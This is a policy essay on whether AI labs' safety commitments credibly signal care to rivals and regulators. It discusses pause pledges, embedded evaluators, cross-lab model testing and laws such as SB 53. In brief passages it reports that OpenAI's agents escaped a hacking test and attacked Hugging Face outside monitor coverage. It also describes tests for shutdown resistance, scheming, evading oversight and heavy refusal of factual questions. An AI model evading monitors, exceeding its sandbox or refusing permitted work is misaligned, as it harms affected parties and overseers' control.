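Tying hands, which means making a commitment that carries penalties if broken, can separate careful labs from careless ones well, because a lab that intends to keep its word expects to lose little. But someone has to notice a breach and penalize the lab for it. A testing facility costs careful and careless labs the same amount to build, so it separates them only if the careful lab gets more use out of it. Investing in interpretable models is more promising, because only a lab that acts on the faults it finds recovers part of its investment.

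CSET's report also compares OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card of about 60 pages on the model's risks and what the company had done about them. Anthropic released its chatbot Claude the same day. It had a version ready in 2022 but had chosen not to be the first company to release such a chatbot. CSET thought the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which had set off a rush among competitors, overshadowed the system card. It considered Anthropic's delay a more credible signal, because Anthropic had given up an early lead to avoid starting such a rush. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board, and Altman objected to the comparison shortly before the board briefly removed him.

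The condition mostly supports CSET's view. A careless lab could easily spare the staff time to write a system card, while a lab that cared only about market share would have been very reluctant to let ChatGPT go first. But Anthropic was then a small company without the computers to serve a mass market, so it may have given up less by delaying than it seems. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that not all signals are intentional. A lab that holds a product back without thinking about how others will see it may even be more convincing, because it wasn't trying to impress anyone.

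### When the careless have more to gain

Patell and Guest (2026) examine a harder version of the problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They write about states, but both problems they describe also affect labs.

One difficulty, called the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state about to dominate the others. An aggressive state will therefore pay sunk and installment costs, pretend to be restrained, and wait. It even has more reason to pay than a restrained state, because it gains more from being left alone. Tying hands also fails if the prize is much bigger than the penalty.

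For a lab, the prize might be an AI that can build its own successors. If the lab would lose reputation worth 14 by breaking a promise, it keeps the promise when the prize is worth 10, but not when it is worth 100. A commenter on the forum LessWrong made a similar point about Anthropic under a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, saying they didn't expect Amodei to announce a mostly fake pause unless superintelligence was less than a few months away. Rivals would most need to rely on the promise during those months.

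Patell and Guest call the other problem "type shift". A state's leaders and their aims change, so a signal that was sincere when the state sent it can later mislead. A lab can change just as much when it takes on new investors or faces more competition.

They consider reducible costs among the more promising remedies and suggest putting assets in escrow, where a third party holds them and the owner forfeits them if it breaks its word. Suppose a lab deposits 20. If an inspector would wrongly find against a careful lab 5% of the time, the deposit costs a careful lab 1 on average. If the inspector would catch a careless lab 60% of the time, the deposit costs a careless lab 12, which is more than the 10 it gains from being believed. But if the inspector would catch it only 40% of the time, the expected cost is 8, and the careless lab makes the deposit too. A deposit can therefore strengthen good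 inspections but can't replace them.

A state could also make aggression impossible, for example by building only AI systems that refuse to help with it. Patell and Guest think this would reassure others completely if they could verify it. Verifying it would require ruling out secret systems, which again means proving an absence.

Restraint is easier to demonstrate if the other side is uncertain and doesn't assume the worst, because it then needs just enough reassurance not to attack. A rival lab is in a similar position, since in the earlier example it needs to be only about two-thirds sure.

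### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because it was so good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could first find and repair flaws in their own software. Amodei later described the model as perhaps the most emblematic sign of AI's power and risks, and said it could disrupt the financial sector and critical infrastructure.

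The revenue Anthropic gave up is hard to estimate. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in about $183 million a day. If general sales of the model had added 5% to that, two months without them cost about $550 million. The 5% is a guess, and revenue was lower in the spring. Anthropic also offered the participants up to $100 million in free use of the model.

Some of the other explanations for the decision would apply to a careless lab too:

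- **Publicity.** A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic did not invent the danger, though the announcement may have made it sound broader than it was.
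- **Scarce compute.** Anthropic charged participants five times as much per token as for its Opus 4.6 model, which suggests that Mythos Preview was expensive to run. A lab without enough chips to serve everyone has to ration access anyway, and loses nothing by calling this caution.
- **Fear of blame.** If criminals had used the model to attack a bank, customers and governments would have blamed Anthropic. Even a lab indifferent to the victims would want to avoid that.

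The lead that Epoch AI found also made waiting less of a sacrifice, because a lab seven months ahead of the trend can hold a product back for two months and still be first.

On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This fits the cautious explanation, because Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release such models once it had safeguards. It also fits the compute explanation, because in two months a company can add chips or reduce the compute a model needs. Rivals could have distinguished the two explanations more easily if Anthropic had published a test in April that the safeguards had to pass before release.

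Suppose 60% of careful labs with such a model would have restricted it, and 30% of careless ones would have done the same for one of the other reasons. The restriction would then have a strength of 2. That is respectable for a single decision, but it concerned only one danger. A lab can make a large sacrifice over the risk it is watching and still miss a precaution elsewhere. Until that same month, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off on the platforms its contractors used, although switching them on would have cost very little.

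### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they were and specified the safeguards each level required. Under the policy, the company would pause training more powerful models if their capabilities advanced faster than it could put those safeguards in place.

This was a clear case of tying hands. The promise cost almost nothing in 2023 and would become costly only when a pause was required. But Anthropic could amend the policy with its board's approval, so it could withdraw the promise at little cost. Suppose a careless lab expected a benefit of 10 from making such a promise, a 50% chance of having to withdraw it, and a cost of 3 if it did. Its expected cost would have been 1.5, well below the benefit. Both careful and careless labs could therefore have made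 the promise, so it was weak evidence from the start.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. According to Time magazine, the company retained a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic judges both conditions itself, and an outsider would struggle to show that either had been met.

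The new policy argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. Futurism quotes it as saying that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Futurism also notes that no strong federal law binding Anthropic's competitors was expected.

The argument is reasonable, and it describes the position of the careful lab in the earlier example, which gets 0 because its rival cuts corners. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it also had competitors. The main difference was probably that in 2023 it could still hope that governments or other labs would adopt similar rules before it had to pause. Some people who worked on such policies have since written that the commitments never had to be ironclad, because part of their purpose was to test practices that regulators could later require.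 That may have been a good reason to make the commitments, but it would do little to reassure a rival that had relied on them.

Anthropic withdrew the promise before anyone had shown that a pause was due, and it announced the change, which is better than quietly ignoring the old policy. This makes little difference to a rival, because a lab that can withdraw a promise just before it becomes burdensome to keep is not bound by it.

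### What did withdrawing it cost?

The most prominent criticism came nine months later. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the MisAnthropic Statement. The statement, as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The organisers also cited the withdrawal of the pause pledge.

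The signatories had little else in common. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists Nobel and Turing prize winners, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, and a well-known campaigner for faster AI development who uses the pseudonym Beff Jezos. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hendrycks, who directs the centre, has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI, which is a reason to check the statement's claims carefully but doesn't make them wrong.

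Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic. Its share sale raised $81 billion, the most on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Hiscott and Hendrycks put the company's initial value at $1.5 trillion. Some investors may have welcomed the end of a pledge that could have stopped the company from training its next product. A week later, the shares briefly fell below their offer price of $83, but AI shares in general were falling that month.

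Anthropic's loss of support was easier to see. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company during 2026. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. One of the speakers was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over AI safety. If Amodei is right that recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, losing this kind of support could make hiring harder. But the researchers and protesters objected mainly to the race towards self-improving AI, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the withdrawn pledge.

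A careless lab that watched this would conclude that it could make a similar promise, withdraw it later and tolerate the consequences. Anthropic's withdrawal therefore made other labs' promises less believable, as well as its own.

### The steps of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei listed several steps Anthropic was already taking without waiting for a law or for its competitors. It had committed to embedded evaluators in September. Amodei hopes to formalise the new steps over time but calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post with the fullest summary of them.

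| Step | What Anthropic gives up | Would it cost a careless lab more? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January or later | At least six weeks of progress | No, both would lose the same weeks |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones | A few days of progress | No |
| Move dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow | Some of its best model builders | Yes |
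| Restrict access to the computers that hold its most sensitive models, and fix over 18,000 security issues | Staff time and convenience | Hardly, since every lab wants to keep thieves out |
| Pause general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve | Sales | Yes, if an outsider decides when the filters are good enough |

The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early that day, a gain of roughly $130 billion if the initial value of $1.5 trillion was based on the offer price. Even a careless lab would gladly make an announcement with that effect. The shares may have risen for other reasons, and one morning's trading is a poor measure of what a delay costs. But the rise makes it hard to argue that the steps must be sincere because they were so expensive.

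In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter there asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would use the time and chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, somebody would blow the whistle. A log of Anthropic's compute use from November to January would be better evidence than either argument. If the chips set aside for pretraining went to other capability work, the delay set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks.

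How much a lab loses by delaying also depends on what its competitors are doing. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after its new safeguards failed. Anthropic therefore lost less ground than it would have against a competitor training at full speed. OpenAI's delay is weaker evidence of care than Anthropic's, because almost any lab would stop after a failure like that.

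Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted Anthropic's delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence than a forced stop would be. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cautions that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances that aren't obvious. According to Nolan, there were rumours that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to their findings on cryptography. Such findings would give any lab a reason to improve its security before training a stronger model, whether or not it was careful in other ways.

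If a new model would make Anthropic's capability research 20% faster, the company loses about three days of progress during the 14-day wait. Even a careless lab could accept that loss. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would mean losing 12 to 18 days of progress on the same assumption.

The mathematician Olle Häggström criticized the gap between the two figures. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days would delay it by 84 days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should delay whatever its competitors do. A lab in an assurance game would behave as Anthropic does, waiting briefly on its own and longer only if others must too. But so would a lab that wanted a reputation for caution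 while giving up as little as possible. The wait is therefore more useful for checking whether Anthropic keeps a promise than for judging its motives.

The staff moves come closest to meeting the condition. According to Nolan, the staff who have already moved came mainly from the teams that train and run Anthropic's models, and will work on safety and security indefinitely. The larger group now moving includes several senior leaders. Any lab that makes such moves loses people who could have built its next model. For a careful lab, the value of their new work offsets part of that loss, but a careless lab doesn't value that work.

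A careless lab could still cheat by relabelling product work as safety work, or by moving people back once the publicity faded. In the summer of 2027, METR's team at Anthropic could check for both by asking the same hundred people what they are working on.

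## Which safety commitments have rivals and regulators acted on?

A lab that believes a rival's safety commitment should behave differently because of it, perhaps by delaying a release it would otherwise have rushed or keeping a safeguard it was about to drop. A commitment was therefore credible to somebody if it led them to change what they did. Praise is not enough, because anyone can give it without changing what they do. Imitation is weak evidence, since a lab can copy a rival's policy for publicity while doubting that the rival will follow it. If a lab takes a precaution because the law requires it, that is no evidence of what the lab thinks of its rivals.

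### What became of earlier promises

A sceptical rival would first check whether AI companies have kept their past commitments. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on subjects from attacking their own models to protecting model weights. Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that the answer was yes. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

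The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), Meta and Amazon (67% each), Nvidia (50%) and Apple (13%). The order at the top means little, because OpenAI beat Anthropic by one question out of 30, and the two researchers initially disagreed on about seven questions per company.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, had published nothing that earned a point, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme to detect insider threats. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. All 16 described what their models can do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway.

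These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that guarded its model weights well but didn't say so got no credit. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't show whether a company did anything because of its promise. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they changed after making a commitment, which is the information this test requires.

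A rival relying on the ranking would have considered OpenAI the most dependable signatory. Eighteen months after the study period, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests that OpenAI's monitors did not cover.

The next large round of promises was narrower and easier to check. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an agreement that 16 companies made in May 2024 and others joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A version of METR's tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from about a year ago shows that 12 of the 20 signatories had published one. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six had published nothing.

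Some of those six may have published frameworks since. But a few people can write one in a few weeks, and months after the deadline, eight of the 20 companies had not produced one for severe AI risks. Three of the six, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, are Chinese, and an American lab has the least information from other sources about Chinese developers.

### Did rivals copy the frameworks because they believed them?

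Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's count also includes Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Although imitation alone doesn't make a safety commitment successful, this one has been the most widely copied in the industry.

But labs had reasons to copy Anthropic that did not depend on trusting it. One person who helped develop the idea behind the frameworks, and who wrote a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, had privately encouraged companies to adopt it. Governments then asked for frameworks at Seoul. Amodei attributes this kind of copying to competition for recruits, and sometimes for customers and press coverage. A company under that pressure would publish a framework even if it expected Anthropic to abandon its own.

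In the early copies, labs also left themselves more room where a commitment would have been burdensome. Anthropic promised to pause development if the required safeguards were not ready. OpenAI ruled out further development of models whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Google said that it would put development on hold "or implement additional protocols", and that it would decide case by case which safeguards each dangerous capability called for. A lab that had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause could have matched it, but Google adopted the format without binding itself as tightly.

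### Testing each other's models

The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in the summer of 2025 came closer to an inspection. Each company relaxed some of its usual external safeguards for the other's tests, and both published their results that August.

| | Anthropic tested OpenAI | OpenAI tested Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
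| **Behaviour tested** | Flattering users, helping with misuse, protecting itself from shutdown, undermining oversight | Putting the developer's rules before the user's, resisting tricks, inventing facts, scheming |
| **Findings in the other lab's favour** | o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models, or better | Claude kept to the developer's rules well and invented few facts |
| **Findings against it** | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped too readily with simulated requests about drugs, weapons and attacks | Claude resisted some tricks less well than o3, and declined up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy |

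The findings are more believable than a lab's report on itself, because each company had a commercial reason to look for faults in the other's models. Each also had a reason to choose tests that its own models did well on, though Anthropic's praise for o3 suggests that Anthropic did not simply do this.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave the other its weights, training data or unreleased models. OpenAI's developer interface hid the raw reasoning of models such as o3, so Anthropic had to judge them mostly by what they did. The tests also did not cover either lab's internal monitoring, which failed at OpenAI a year later.

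The exchange required some trust and went beyond praise, since OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the other access to its models with fewer safeguards and let it publish the faults it found. But there is no sign that either took more care afterwards because of what it had learned about the other. OpenAI said its newer model, GPT-5, had already improved on several of the weaknesses, but it had built that model before the results came out. In the same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety tests.

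### Promises that depend on rivals

Labs have written their beliefs about rivals into their safety frameworks, but mostly as a reason to relax their own safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

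Anthropic and Google had similar clauses before OpenAI added its own. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the ground that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government to act. Google's framework of February 2025 made its adoption of the protocols depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

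Such clauses can help to keep labs careful. In the earlier example of two labs, a lab that cuts corners while its rival stays careful gets 5. But if the careful lab can see this and quickly do the same, the lab that cut corners first ends up with about 2, which is less than the 4 it would have got by staying careful. Rivals can also test the safeguards in OpenAI's clause for themselves, because those safeguards are on released systems.

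A lab could loosen its safeguards because it misjudged its rival. Suppose each of two labs has a 10% chance each year of wrongly concluding that the other has released a dangerous system without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake within three years is 47%. That lab would then loosen its own safeguards, giving the other a real reason to respond. OpenAI's conditions make such a spiral less likely, but the company itself decides whether it has met them.

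OpenAI's clause lets it do less if a rival is careless but doesn't require it to do more if a rival is careful. Anthropic's current policy does contain commitments to do more if rivals are careful, but the company has not announced that any rival has done enough to trigger them.

OpenAI does not appear to have used its clause. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause is the best-documented case of a lab changing a safety commitment because of what it believed about its rivals. Judging by changes in behaviour, labs' signals that they are moving fast have been more credible than their signals that they are being careful.

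### Who followed Anthropic on embedded evaluators?

Amodei's promise of 12 September 2026 to host outside evaluators drew a faster response than any earlier commitment. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that Musk and Altman supported the plan within hours, although Musk is a bitter critic of Altman and both compete with Anthropic. Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access" too. Three days later, Politico reported that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require all frontier labs to embed outside evaluators. Musk proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies test one another's models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

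More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations soon set out what the promise should mean in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter cites posts by Amodei, Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as calls for embedded evaluation. It asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the lab, and be able to publish what access they had.

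In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (summarised in Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Two days after that summary appeared, Anthropic announced the METR team. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

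OpenAI took another month. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and check whether OpenAI would notice.
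- **METR** will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed during its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
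- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug its training. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its findings.

The terms give assessors less access than an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

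Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are useful to a rival because they let an evaluator show where the lab hindered the evaluation.

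Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge, and thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but the open letter's condition on commercial ties was meant for cases like this. The assessments also focus on chosen training runs and questions, and none includes a promise of the complete register of internal tests that would have exposed the gap before the Hugging Face attack.

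The other three developers had done less by early December:

| | What its leaders had said | What it had done |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Altman promised "employee-like access" | Signed up four assessors, with narrower access than that |
| **Google** | Hassabis backed embedded evaluation | Ran a double-blind test of one model, before the September pledges; no embedded team made public |
| **xAI** | Musk backed Anthropic's plan and proposed tests by rivals | No embedded team made public |
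| **Meta** | Signed the White House Accord | No embedded team made public |

Google's test is the enclave pilot that *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August, so it came too early to be a response to Anthropic. Google and Meta also took part in METR's assessment of internal AI agents earlier in the year. All these companies may still name an outside auditor before the White House Accord's deadline at the end of December.

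OpenAI's pilot is still the best example of one lab's commitment changing what another did. Altman made the pledge on the same day as Amodei, and four outside teams now have access they lacked in the summer. But OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge, and it had its own reasons to bring in outsiders after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also didn't need to believe Anthropic to match it, because a lab that thought Anthropic's evaluators were a publicity stunt would have had just as much reason to announce its own.

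### Has any lab slowed down because it trusted a rival?

No public evidence shows that any lab has slowed down, delayed a model or kept an expensive safeguard because it believed a rival was being careful. The closest cases are two delays in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's delay followed a failure of its own safeguards. Anthropic's delay came while OpenAI was going more slowly, which fits the idea that labs will be careful together, but Amodei did not present it as a response to anything OpenAI had proved.

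A lab might have trusted a rival without saying so. Saying publicly that it slowed down because a competitor had could draw antitrust scrutiny, so companies have a reason to give other explanations. A private decision of this kind would still do some good, but it could not reassure other labs.

OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act suggests that labs might instead accept a law that binds all of them. A lab that would be careful if its rivals were, but can't tell whether they are, should want such a law. A lab might also support the bill for credit while expecting it to fail. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators can't change how companies behave without other measures, such as common standards and a duty for companies to fix the problems evaluators find.

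### What became law

Regulators have acted on several of the labs' commitments, mostly by making them compulsory. The 2023 White House commitments were meant to last only until laws covered the same issues. After the Seoul summit, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the new promises but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

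California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The European Union's AI Act has bound developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show compliance by following the act's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which includes a safety chapter for the most capable models.

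| What labs did voluntarily | California's SB 53 | The EU's Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish a safety framework** | They must publish one and follow it | They must write one and give it to the EU's AI Office; the public may get only a summary |
| **Describe each new model's risks** | They must publish a report by the time of release | They must send a detailed report to the AI Office |
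| **Disclose serious incidents** | They must tell the state within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | They must tell regulators within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Invite outside evaluators** | They must say whether they used any | They must use them, with some exceptions |
| **Hold back a dangerous model** | No duty beyond the lab's own framework | They must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable, by criteria the lab sets in advance |

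New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's version would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's.

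Lawmakers thus accepted the labs' documents as a starting point, but did not rely on the labs' promises to keep writing and following them. SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they are following their frameworks. A framework is therefore somewhat stronger evidence of care than it was in 2023, because a careless lab now risks a penalty for ignoring its own framework.

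The more demanding commitments have mostly stayed voluntary. None of the three laws requires a lab to devote a set share of its compute to safety, give evaluators employee-like access, or slow down when its rivals do. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits, but the legislature removed that requirement. The European code goes furthest, though a company can decline to sign it and show compliance in another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

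The federal government has relied on voluntary promises more than any other authority has. President Trump responded to the events of September with an accord that carries no penalties. Judged by changed behaviour, the accord might suggest that the administration found the labs credible, but the administration might equally have opposed regulation whatever the labs had promised.

### What enforcement has followed

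The first well-known complaint under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required, as Fortune reported. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high", and the watchdog argued that this rating triggered safeguards to stop the model from acting on its own in ways its developers didn't want. OpenAI replied that its framework required these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office declined to comment, and no penalty over the release is publicly known.

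The dispute shows that making labs follow their own frameworks also gives them a legal reason to write vague promises, because the state can now enforce precise ones more easily. Vague promises make the frameworks less useful to a rival.

The attack on Hugging Face exposed another limit, because it may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Most of the definition depends on death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and the attack caused none of these. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether agents that broke out of a hacking test meet those conditions.

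Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine is publicly known, but four months is a short time to build a case, so the lack of fines is poor evidence that developers have complied.

Even if regulators actively enforced the rules, rivals would be slow to learn what they found. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and European developers send their full model reports to the AI Office, not to one another. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an aggregated, anonymized summary of incidents each year. The summary could show rivals that incidents had become more common, but not which lab had them.
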